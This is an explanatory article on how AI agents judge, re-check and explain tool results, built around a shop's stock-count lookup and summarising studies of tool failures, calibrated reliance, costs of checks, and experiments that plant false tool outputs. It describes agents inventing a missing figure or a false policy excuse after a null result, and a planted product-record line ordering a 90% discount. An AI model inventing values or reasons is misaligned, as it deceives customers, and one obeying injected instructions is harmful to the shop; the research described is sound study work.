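# How AI agents trust, re-check and explain the results of their tools

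## What an agent can and cannot know about a tool result

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is any program the model can have run for it, such as a web search, a calculator, a database query, or another language model with its own task. Models learn from text that ends at some date and hold no private records, so a tool is often an agent's only way to find a current price, a bank balance or the number of boxes in a warehouse. The agent then acts on whatever the tool returns, and may quote the figure to a customer, order more goods because of it, or use it in the next step of a longer task.

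Some agents repeat false figures, while others discard correct ones or look them up again unnecessarily. When a tool malfunctions, an agent may also invent the missing figure or an explanation for why it is missing. Most of the experiments on these failures date from 2026. To judge these failures fairly, it helps to know that an agent has little more than a short piece of text to go on when it makes such a choice.

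### One call from request to answer

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent how many units of a product are in stock. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives an account of a tool call that fits this example well, and its test set includes a similar query, for the stock quantity of a product coded SKU-7GX42.

Before the customer arrives, the shop's developer gives the model a definition of each tool. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a page of the company's developer documentation, lists three parts: a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the inputs. The shop might have a tool named `get_stock`, with the description "returns the stock quantity for a product" and a single input, the product code.

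When the question comes in, the model writes a call containing the tool's name and the product code. It cannot run the tool itself. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Anthropic Claude tool use*, the model "requests that you run the tool on its behalf", where "you" means the developer's application. The part of the application that does this is called the harness. It runs the agent, passes on its calls and brings back the results. Developers can write their own harness or use Anthropic's ready-made one, the tool runner, which executes the tools, handles the exchange of requests and responses, and keeps track of the conversation.

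The tool looks up the product and returns something like `{"status": "ok", "data": {"quantity": 140}}`. The quantity is the payload, the content the agent asked for. The status is part of the envelope, the information sent with the payload about how the call went. The harness adds both to the conversation, and the model answers that the shop has 140 units.

Sethi and colleagues write the last step as a function, *y* = M(*q*, *s*, *c*, *z*), where *y* is the answer, M the model, *q* the customer's question, *s* the developer's standing instructions, *c* the call and *z* what the tool returned. The number of boxes on the shelf is not an input, so it can affect the answer only through *z*. The database may have produced the 140 a second ago, or the harness may have found a 140 left over from yesterday. If the text of *z* is the same in both cases, the model's inputs are the same too, and it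 cannot tell the cases apart however carefully it reads.

### Failures with a signal and failures without one

Tools fail often enough that the envelope has a place for saying so. A signalled failure appears in the envelope, for instance as the status "error". An unsignalled failure arrives with the status "ok" and a payload that does not answer the question. Sethi and colleagues test eight types of failure, two signalled and six unsignalled. Applied to the stock lookup, they would look roughly like this:

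| Type of failure | Status | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | An error code and no quantity |
| Timeout | error | A notice that the call ran past its time limit |
| Corrupted value | ok | `#Zx!!` where the number should be |
| Empty result | ok | `null`, with a message that the query returned no rows |
| Redacted value | ok | The word REDACTED where the number should be |
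| Wrong structure | ok | The product's name and price, but no quantity |
| Stale value | ok | A quantity that has expired or is out of date |
| Truncated result | ok | A record that breaks off before the quantity |

Whether a payload is valid depends on the question as well as the payload. A record with a name and a price is valid if the customer asked for the price. An empty result is easier to misread, because `null` might mean that the shop has sold out, the product code does not exist, or the database has lost the record. An agent that turns `null` into "none left" gives the customer a figure that the tool did not supply, which Sethi and colleagues count as a fabrication.

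An attentive reader could catch most of the failures in the table from the payload alone, but not a well-formed false number. If the database records 140 items and the shelf holds 12, the payload looks the same as it would if the shelf held 140. The agent can find the error only by using something outside the result: a second source, a remark earlier in the conversation, or general knowledge that makes 140 implausible for this shop.

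### What stays out of view

The agent can read the payload, the status, its own call and the tool's description. Sometimes it also gets a timestamp, but this may not show how old the data is. A stock count marked "Retrieved at 14:02" was looked up at 14:02, but the warehouse may have last counted the boxes on Monday.

A harness can change a tool's result, or hide how it was obtained, without leaving any trace in the text the model reads. It can cut a long result to fit the model's input limit. A cut in the middle of a record is obvious, but a table cut after 50 of its 200 rows looks complete, and an agent that adds up the stock in those rows will report too little. Some harnesses have a second model condense long results, and that model may drop a qualifier such as "includes reserved items". A harness can also retry a call that timed out and pass on only the successful attempt, so the agent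 doesn't see the timeout. Developers can disclose all of this in the envelope, but the loop doesn't require it.

Caching belongs on the same list. Caching a result means keeping a copy so that later requests for the same thing can be answered without repeating the work, as web browsers do with pictures. *Tool Cache Agent*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, describes a working cache for agents' tool results. A component between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and computes a key from the tool's name and inputs. If the cache holds a result under that key, the agent gets that result and the tool doesn't run. Otherwise, the tool runs and the component stores the result.

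It is hard to know how long a cached result stays accurate. In this design, a language model reads the tool descriptions and separates the tools that read data from those that change it. Arithmetic results can stay in the cache indefinitely, while results from a live data source get a short expiry time or are not cached at all. When a tool changes data, the cache removes the results affected by the change. For example, after an agent deletes an order, the cache drops its stored copy of that order. In one test on film recommendations, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B took 13.15 seconds per task with the cache and 21.31 seconds without it, at the same accuracy.

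Such a system would be less reliable for a stock count. Its rules clear a stored result only when one of the agent's own tools makes a change. If warehouse staff scan sixty newly delivered boxes into another program, no rule applies, and the old count stays in the cache until it expires. So an agent that gets 140 twice in a row and tells the customer that the second figure came from a cache could be right, but it has no grounds for saying so, because it would also get 140 twice if the stock had not changed.

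### Confidence and reliance

An agent has to decide how far to depend on a tool result that it cannot fully assess. Its confidence is how likely it thinks the result is to be correct, or how likely it says it is. Its reliance is what it does with the result. An agent can act on a result despite expressing doubt about it, as when a model writes that a figure may be out of date and then places an order based on it.

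*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) builds on this difference. It defines calibrated reliance as choosing the action, such as delegating, checking or taking over the work, with the lowest expected total cost given the evidence so far. An agent therefore can't decide what to do from confidence alone. A stock count that is nearly always right may be worth rechecking before the shop promises its last 140 units to a hospital. If a customer wants only two units and every plausible error still leaves dozens, the agent may not need to check even a count that is often wrong.

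Chu and Huang found that models can respond correctly to evidence and still choose the wrong action. In 36 pairs of histories, they changed either a partner's record or the rules behind it, and checked whether a model changed its choice when it should. Claude Sonnet 5 switched or held steady as expected in every pair, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 86.1% of pairs. In one scenario, it was cheapest to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and move to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models responded to the record, but they chose more protection than it called for. The partners were simulated collaborators with published rules and costs, so the result applies to a database lookup only by analogy, and 36 pairs is a small sample.

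The terms for the two kinds of error predate language models and come from research on people who work with automatic systems, such as pilots and plant operators. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call it misuse when people rely on automation too much, for example when they stop monitoring it. They call it disuse when people neglect or switch off automation that would have helped them, as can happen with an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance, which is a behaviour, without fully determining it. Trusting a system more than its abilities justify leads to misuse, and trusting it less leads to disuse. Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows differences between parts of a system and changes over time. This matters for tools because an agent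 may be right to rely on the stock database in general but wrong to rely on it the day after it stopped updating.

The labels apply to AI agents more easily than the explanations do. A pilot gets to know one autopilot over hundreds of hours, but a model that starts each conversation from scratch may have only the tool's description and the results of a few calls to judge the tool by.

### Five ways to go wrong

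In the shop, the failures would look like this:

- **Accepting a false result.** The tool returns 140, an earlier message in the conversation reported that the product had almost sold out, and the agent promises the customer 100 units anyway.
- **Rejecting a sound result.** The tool correctly returns 140, and the agent answers 40 because that seems more usual for a small shop.
- **Checking without need.** The customer wants two units, the tool returns 140, and the agent calls it three more times.
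- **Inventing a value.** The tool returns `null`, and the agent answers 85.
- **Inventing a reason.** The tool returns `null`, and the agent tells the customer that company policy forbids it to disclose stock levels.

Accepting a false result is misuse, and rejecting a sound one is disuse. Needless checking is harder to classify, since the agent may still use the result after spending more effort than necessary. The two inventions do not fit the old scheme, because the tool has given the agent nothing to rely on. An agent can invent a reason even when its decision is right, as in the last example, where the agent was correct to withhold a number but gave a false explanation.

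A bad outcome does not by itself prove bad judgement. If the tool had a good record, nothing in the conversation cast doubt on its count of 140, and a mistake would have mattered little, the agent was right to pass the figure on, even though the shelf held only 12. A fair test of misuse therefore has to give the agent access to some clue to the error, or make the stakes high enough to justify a check.

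### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave, groups tool results with documents and search results as "conversational inputs". When one copy of Claude directs others, the output they return is also a conversational input. The document asks Claude to use good judgement about these inputs. Claude might reasonably trust an established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. The passage bases trust on the quality of the tool and doesn't address the consequences of a mistake, which make up half of Chu and Huang's definition of calibrated reliance.

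The constitution's standard of honesty, which includes "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", also applies to tool results. An agent that makes up a policy to explain a `null` falls short of that standard, even if its refusal is prudent.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version of the Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In the shop, the agent knows that the tool returned 140 but not how old the figure is, and it should not imply otherwise. The new version's guidance on context also covers context from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec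 regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Newsroom America describes that guidance as dealing with what such material reveals about people's intentions and preferences, which is a different matter from whether a stock count is correct. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Both companies have also written about instructions that appear in a tool result. For example, a supplier might write in the product record that the agent should offer every buyer a 90% discount. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat such a line as information about the record, not as a command. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, took the same position in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the ranking of whose instructions prevail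 "fundamentally unchanged" in the new version. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Defending against it is a separate problem from judging whether a result is true, because an agent that ignores the planted discount must still decide whether to believe the 140.

Many developers build their agents on ready-made frameworks, which come with standing instructions for the model. Sethi and colleagues read the instructions shipped with nine such frameworks and found no guidance on how to respond when a tool call fails or returns useless data.

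## When a further check is worth its cost

An agent that receives a stock count of 140 can pass the figure on at once or check it first. It might query a second database, ask another model to review the result, or have someone count the boxes in the warehouse. Such checks can be slow and expensive. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of agents that work in several steps, found that checking a single output could make a run take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much.

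### The rule for one check

A single check is worth buying when

*chance that the result is wrong* × *chance that the check catches and repairs the error* × *loss from the error* > *cost of the check*

Suppose a wrong stock count costs the shop 50 dollars in refunds, and a 1-dollar check catches and repairs 90% of errors. If 2% of counts are wrong, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 50 = 0.90 dollars on average, so the agent should skip it. If 10% are wrong, it saves 4.50 dollars, so the agent should run it. The break-even error rate is about 2.2%. At an error rate of 2%, the check becomes worthwhile once a mistake costs more than about 56 dollars.

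*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a version of this rule for a chain of agents that pass work to one another. This version also multiplies the benefit by the chance that the agent doesn't spoil the next step by itself. If the shop's agent garbles one answer in five whatever the tool returns, the benefit at a 10% error rate drops from 4.50 to 3.60 dollars. The rule also helps in choosing between checks. A 3-dollar check that catches 95% of errors would save only 0.25 dollars more than the 1-dollar check, so it isn't worth the extra 2 dollars. Anand and Singh tested their formulas on simulated data, which supports the mathematics but doesn't measure how real agents behave.

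The simple rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose a check gives the right verdict on 90% of correct stock counts and 90% of incorrect ones. If 20 of 1,000 counts are wrong, the check flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so most of its alarms are false. If 100 are wrong, it flags 90 wrong counts and 90 correct ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, describes this problem in practice. Checking citations with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as using rule-based programs, and it is worthwhile mainly where bad citations are common or a person reviews the flagged ones.

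### Asking the same tool again

A check catches fewer errors if it can go wrong in the same way as the original result. If the 140 in the database is wrong, a second query reads the same record and returns 140 again. It has no chance of catching the error, so it has no benefit, however large the potential loss. The second 140 therefore gives the agent no more reason to believe the figure.

A repeat call can catch temporary errors, such as a value garbled in transmission. But if four out of five errors are permanent, it can catch at most 20% of all errors. With a 10% error rate and a loss of $50 per error, the repeat call is worth at most $1. If the two results differ, the agent still has to find out which is right.

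This distinction affects how to read the results of *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), which gave two Claude models mathematical problems and secretly replaced a tool result with a plausible wrong one. In 11 of the 55 trials where the harness told the models to review their work, the model repeated the identical call. The repeated call returned the true value only because the experiment corrupted at most one call per problem.

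Agreement between several answers is just as weak a signal if they all rest on the same evidence. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Mistral-7B questions about company filings, five times each, first with the correct passage and then with the relevant figure altered. The five answers agreed with each other 55% of the time when the passage was correct and 59% when it was altered, while the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to zero. Checking the answers against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, and checking them against the original caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, another small model, the figures were 68% and 90%. The 77% and 90% are upper limits, because the second source was always correct. In the shop example with a 10% error rate, raising the catch rate from 35% to 77% would raise the value of a check from $1.75 to $3.85.

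Growing doubt about a tool can therefore be a reason to stop using it for checks. In Anand and Singh's model, a check that depends on the tool and uses few resources may be the best choice while the tool is probably working properly. As signs of a fault build up, the best choice can become an independent check, or no check at all if the independent one would use more resources than it saves.

Repeating a call can also do harm if the call changes something. If a request to ship an order times out after the warehouse has received it, repeating the request ships the goods twice. In the experiments in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking after an unclear failure often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Looking up the current state first reduced the duplicates.

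### Information that cannot change the decision

The value of information is how much a check is expected to reduce loss by improving later decisions, before subtracting the check's fee. A Stanford University teaching slide states the main consequence: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." A more accurate count is therefore worth nothing to the customer who wants only two of the 140 units.

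Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check cannot lower the average loss of an action the agent will take regardless. In the shop example, a 10% chance of error and a loss of 50 dollars give accepting the order an expected loss of 5 dollars. A check that is right 90% of the time passes 82% of counts, which then have a 1.2% chance of error and an expected loss of 0.61 dollars. It fails the other 18%, which have a 50% chance of error and an expected loss of 25 dollars. If the agent accepts the order either way, the average loss is still 5 dollars.

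The check is valuable once the agent is willing to decline the order when the count fails. If declining costs 5 dollars, the average loss falls from 5 dollars to 1.40, so the check saves 3.60 dollars on average before its 1-dollar fee.

With these numbers, the best decision depends on the loss from a mistake. Below about 21 dollars, the agent should accept the order unchecked. Between 21 and about 310 dollars, it should check. Above that, it should decline immediately, because a 1.2% chance of error remains even if the count passes. Wang and colleagues prove that an imperfect check produces thresholds of this kind, though if the check is expensive, there may be no range in which it is worth running. Their example is a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it for printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable, and decline if it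 can't. In ToolSandbox, a test environment for agents with tools, a program that weighed checks this way spent 33.9% less on them than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and neither approved a harmful action.

According to the Stanford slide, free information cannot leave a decision maker worse off, since they can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) studies an exception, where looking itself has consequences. Reading a message may send a receipt to its author, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. In the paper's test stories, models could read records before travelling back in time to change an event, but they could not change anything they had read about. In one story, looking at an unnecessary photograph cut the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Across 30 stories that contained a harmful record, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of attempts and DeepSeek Flash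 in 4%. A reminder attached to every record cut Sonnet's rate to 1%.

### Several decisions in a row

Feedback from one decision can also improve later ones. Chu and Huang calculate the full cost of an action with two equations:

Qₜ(h, a) = E[cₜ | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) · Vₜ₊₁(h, a, o)

Vₜ(h) = minₐ Qₜ(h, a)

Here *t* is the round and *h* is the history, meaning the rules of the task and everything the agent has done and observed so far. The action *a* might be delegating a job or buying a test, and E[cₜ | h, a] is its expected cost in the current round, including fees and losses from failed work. P(o | h, a) is the probability that the agent then receives feedback *o*. Vₜ₊₁(h, a, o) is the lowest expected cost of the remaining rounds after that feedback, and the sum Σₒ averages this cost over all possible feedback, weighted by probability. Q is therefore the expected total cost of taking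 action *a* now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and V is Q for the best action. Each task has three rounds, so V₄ is zero and the solution works backwards from the last round.

One task consists of three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each job, the agent can either delegate to a partner for free and see whether the partner succeeds, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. For each type of work, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to good or weak with equal odds.

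If the partner succeeds at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected loss of 3.18, which is less than the backup fee of 3.5. If the partner fails, the expected loss rises to 5.88 and the backup is better. An agent that bought a backup in the first round has no such evidence and should pay for another in the last. Seeing the first outcome lowers the expected cost of the last job from 3.5 to 3.27, so the information is worth 0.23. Delegating the first job also saves 0.68 immediately, so the expected total is 6.63, compared with 7.54 for starting with a backup. The outcome of the Y job doesn't affect the last decision, because the partner's abilities at X and Y are independent.

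### How seven models chose

Chu and Huang's benchmark contains 324 scenarios with three decisions each. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as following advice, dividing work and responding to alarms. Chu and Huang worked through every possible sequence of actions and feedback to calculate an exact best policy, which gives the lowest-cost action for any history. They then ran seven models through each scenario once, without access to tools.

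The last two columns of the table below come from 74 scenarios in which a model could test one of two partners before work began. Skipping the test was best in 32 of them, and testing was best in the other 42.

| Model | Correct decisions | All three decisions correct | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
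| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a current model can do the task. Some of the other scores were lower partly because of formatting. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario, so DeepSeek never reached 82 of its decisions and Qwen never reached 98. DeepSeek's choices had the second-lowest extra cost, after Sol's.

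The six other models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total. Of these, 61 had no value even before subtracting the fee, because their results could not reduce any later cost. In 17 scenarios neither available test had any value, yet Sonnet bought a test in 15 of them and Gemini in 12. One of the two partners might be replaced later, and 107 of the 108 tests were of the partner who would stay. A result about that partner remains relevant for longer, but in these scenarios it was not worth the price. Zhang cites two related findings from 2026. Lee and colleagues found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision, and Sun and colleagues found that agents call real tools unnecessarily.

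The remaining 47 tests had some value, but less than their fee. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples, but the result would reduce later expected losses by only 0.046. Sol skipped the test. The other six models bought it, which raised their expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Gemini's test came back positive and Gemini made the best choice in both later rounds, so a review of the final outcome alone would not have shown that buying the test was a mistake. The waste was about 2.5% of the total, which does little damage in a single task but would add up over thousands.

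Some models also skipped tests they should have run. Haiku had trouble recognising which tests were useful. It skipped testing in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was best, and ran 21 unnecessary tests in other scenarios. Telling it to test less often would therefore reduce the second kind of error but increase the first.

Models were often worse at noticing information that came with ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but gave feedback that reduced later costs by more. In one of these, an agent planning a route could reserve two advisers' routes or follow one adviser, at expected immediate costs of 1.837 and 1.860. Following one adviser would show whether that adviser was reliable, while reserving both routes would show only whether at least one of them worked. Following one adviser lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.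 Sol made the better long-term choice in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none.

Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart that offered similar feedback as a separate audit for a fee. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but it chose the immediate saving in every original version. It paid for information labelled as a check but overlooked what it could learn from how it divided the work.

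Another 74 scenarios let models improve a partner's work as well as test it. In an assembly task, help would raise one partner's chance of success from 69% to about 85%, and the other's from 55% to 77.5%. Helping the first partner had a lower expected total cost (12.385 against 14.313) because later work depended more on that partner. Sonnet chose the second, whose chance of success would rise more. Eight of its nine errors in these scenarios were of this kind.

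### What exact probabilities changed

A model can choose poorly because it misjudges its partner or because it draws the wrong conclusion from a sound judgement. To separate the two, Chu and Huang reran 24 scenarios, this time giving the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner but no recommended action. They compared decisions from the two runs that followed the same history.

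The results were mixed. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Sol, which had made no errors in these scenarios, made one. Qwen had the largest apparent gain, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20. Better formatting explains much of that gain, since six of Qwen's eight corrected decisions in the matched comparison replaced invalid answers.

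Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, found a much larger effect in a simple game. One of three boxes held a prize, and the model could either commit to a box or first open one to check it, which shrank the prize. The best strategy is to commit once the chance that a box holds the prize exceeds the fraction of the prize that would be left after another check. When the researchers told the small model Qwen3-8B the probabilities, it matched the best strategy in 94% of games, up from 23%. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it did so in only 20% of games, even when given the probabilities.

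In one experiment, Qwen3-8B needed the added numbers to determine which box was most likely to hold the prize. In the other, Chu and Huang's models could already calculate the probabilities from the rules, so the extra information only saved them that step.

### The numbers that real tools lack

Chu and Huang's prompts contain everything needed to find the best action, including how often each kind of partner succeeds and the cost of a failure and of each test. Nobody tells an agent using a real stock tool that 2% of the counts are wrong or that a broken promise costs 50 dollars. The benchmark therefore measures how well models use figures they are given, and cannot show whether even Sol would make good decisions if it had to estimate them. Its scenarios also end after three rounds, while a shop's agent may use the same database for months.

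Ding and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities in their more realistic tasks. For factual questions, they prompted Qwen3-8B to rate its confidence in its answer, then adjusted that rating based on how accurate it had been on other questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. Giving the model these estimates improved its decisions about when to search, but its average score, which rewarded correct answers and penalised searching, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

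A shop could collect similar data by occasionally counting the stock on its shelves and comparing the counts with the database. The estimated error rate wouldn't have to be precise, since the agent only needs to know whether the rate is above or below the break-even point. If a check costs 1 dollar and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error costs 50 dollars, the agent should check if it estimates the error rate at anywhere between 5% and 20%, and skip the check if it is confident that the rate is below 1%.

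## Accepting wrong results

In an early test, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five models from the time of GPT-4 a calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message. Accuracy fell up to 47% below the models' best without a calculator, and the models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

Two years later, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on 14 newer models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The tests used web search; a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes; and a sub-agent, a second language model that reads a document and reports back. For each tool, the researchers took a correct result, changed only the part that mattered for the answer, and let the agent continue as usual.

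### Planting the errors

The search test used 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries, and each query returned up to five web pages. Another model rewrote the pages before the agent saw them, so that they supported a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In other runs, the pages gave the invented name "Teslan Fengrave" or "11", the answer to a different question in the set.

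The sub-agent's task was to summarise three documents from a pool of 45. The agent received a five-sentence summary of each document but never the document itself. One version of the test replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, stated that the design relies on convolution instead of attention. Another version kept the summary's true claims and added a false one.

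The code executor handled 300 calculations, such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. After the agent's program had run, the harness multiplied or divided every number in the output by

r = 1 + p/100

and flipped the sign in half of the problems. For smaller errors, *p* was a random number between 1 and 100, and for larger ones between 101 and 10,000. With *p* = 20, a correct 140 would come back as 168, 116.667, −168 or −116.667.

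The adoption rate is the number of final answers that use the planted content, divided by the number of cases in which the agent received it. The override rate is the same fraction, but only for items that the agent gets right without the tool. Yang and colleagues included an item in this group if the agent answered it correctly in at least two of three runs without a tool. Suppose an agent receives false answers to 100 questions and repeats 68 of them. Its adoption rate is 68%. If it gets 50 of those questions right without the tool, but repeats the false answer to 28 of those 50, its override rate is 56%.

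A program graded the calculations, and a language model judged the other answers. When judging whether an agent had adopted a wrong result, the model agreed with the majority of human labellers on 98.5% of 200 search answers and 94.4% of 126 summaries. Most of its mistakes were missed cases of adoption, so the true adoption rates may be slightly higher.

### How often agents repeated them

The table shows averages over the 14 models.

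| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
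| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents repeated implausible errors less often, so they were not copying blindly. But they accepted an invented name about three times as often as an unrelated answer, presumably because "Teslan Fengrave" looks like the name of a chancellor. In calculations, the sign of the result mattered more than the size of the error. Agents adopted smaller errors in 56.3% of runs when the sign stayed correct and in 14.7% when it flipped. The 35.5% in the table is the average of these two rates.

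No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the smaller calculation errors, but 67.7% of plausible search errors and 49.9% of replaced claims in summaries. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the calculations without a tool, but still adopted 60.4% of the tool's false results.

Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters adopted 22.5% of the replaced claims, compared with 61.4% for the 12-billion version. GPT-OSS was an exception, as its 120-billion version accepted slightly more false calculations than the 20-billion one (58.0% compared with 54.6%). Step-by-step reasoning cut the larger Qwen3 model's adoption from 75.7% to 57.7% in search and from 37.9% to 19.2% in calculations. But both Qwen3 models gave up slightly more of what they knew about the documents when they reasoned first.

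Agents also adopted errors more often when they were less likely to know the correct answer. In search, adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. In summaries, it rose from 24.0% for well-known older papers to 55.4% for papers published after the models' training data ended. In calculations, agents adopted false sums in 13.0% of runs and false logarithms in 57.1%. GPT-OSS-120B accepted every false logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

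However, knowing a stable fact gave the models little protection. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered pages. The override rate in search was between 53% and 57% whether facts never changed, changed slowly or changed quickly.

### Longer tasks and larger models

Single questions and one-line calculations are easy to control, but they differ from most of the work people give to agents. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three harder sets of problems, with fewer models. On questions that require several facts in sequence, agents adopted 58.9% of the planted search answers and gave up 47.3% of the answers they knew. On mathematical word problems with a code executor, both rates were about 21%.

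The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long documents, which the agent could answer only from a sub-agent's report or from memory. When one decisive sentence in the report was changed, the agent gave the planted answer in 94.7% of cases, and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate is less alarming than it looks, because some of the answers that counted as known were probably lucky guesses. Each question had four options, so an agent guessing at random would get at least two out of three attempts right on about 16% of questions, and average accuracy without the report was only 40.3%.

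Models also did worse when two tools gave false results in the same task. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and calculate with it. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when the tools worked correctly. When the tools returned both a false fact and a false calculation, the models solved 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from web search.

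The 14 models include no large model from Anthropic or OpenAI's main line, so Yang and colleagues ran 90 of the search questions on four systems of that kind.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for the override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5–50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6–54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6–54.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8–46.8% |

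These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but the intervals are wide, and here a question counted as known after one correct answer without the tool. Sonnet 5 received the planted answer on only 60% of the questions, which left little data. The table also doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done, which is newer than GPT-5.4 and made almost no mistakes in Chu and Huang's benchmark.

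### The same number from a tool and from a user

A shop's agent might read a stock count in the database or hear it from a customer. Yang and colleagues tested whether the source matters by giving six of the models the same false content without using a tool. In some runs the user supplied it, for example after writing "Here's what I found online". In others it appeared in the prompt under the heading "Context". The table shows how often the models adopted the false content.

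| False content | As a tool result | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search pages | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether a wrong claim came from the user or a tool hardly mattered for summaries and mattered only a little for search. For calculations, the override rate fell from 39.4% when the claim came from the user to 0.2% when it came from a tool. A likely reason is that the models can do most of these calculations themselves. When a user claims that a logarithm is 9.2, the model works it out and ignores the claim. When it has a code executor, it writes a program instead, so it may have no answer of its own to compare with the output. A model can't calculate who is chancellor, which would explain why the source mattered less for search.

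The comparison has a flaw, though. The instructions for runs with the code executor included "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the runs with a user-supplied number had no tool. The instructions for working without a tool included a line telling the model to solve the problem itself. The user-supplied runs may have kept that line, since the corresponding search runs kept their no-tool instructions. If so, a model that ignored the user's number was following its instructions. The 38-point gap therefore reflects a change in the whole task, and the label "tool result" may account for only part of it.

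In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) kept the number fixed and varied its source. In all nine models tested on arithmetic, the model's leaning before it saw the number influenced its answer less when the number came from a tool than when it came from a user. This is evidence that the source itself has an effect, but it does not show that the effect is as large as 38 points.

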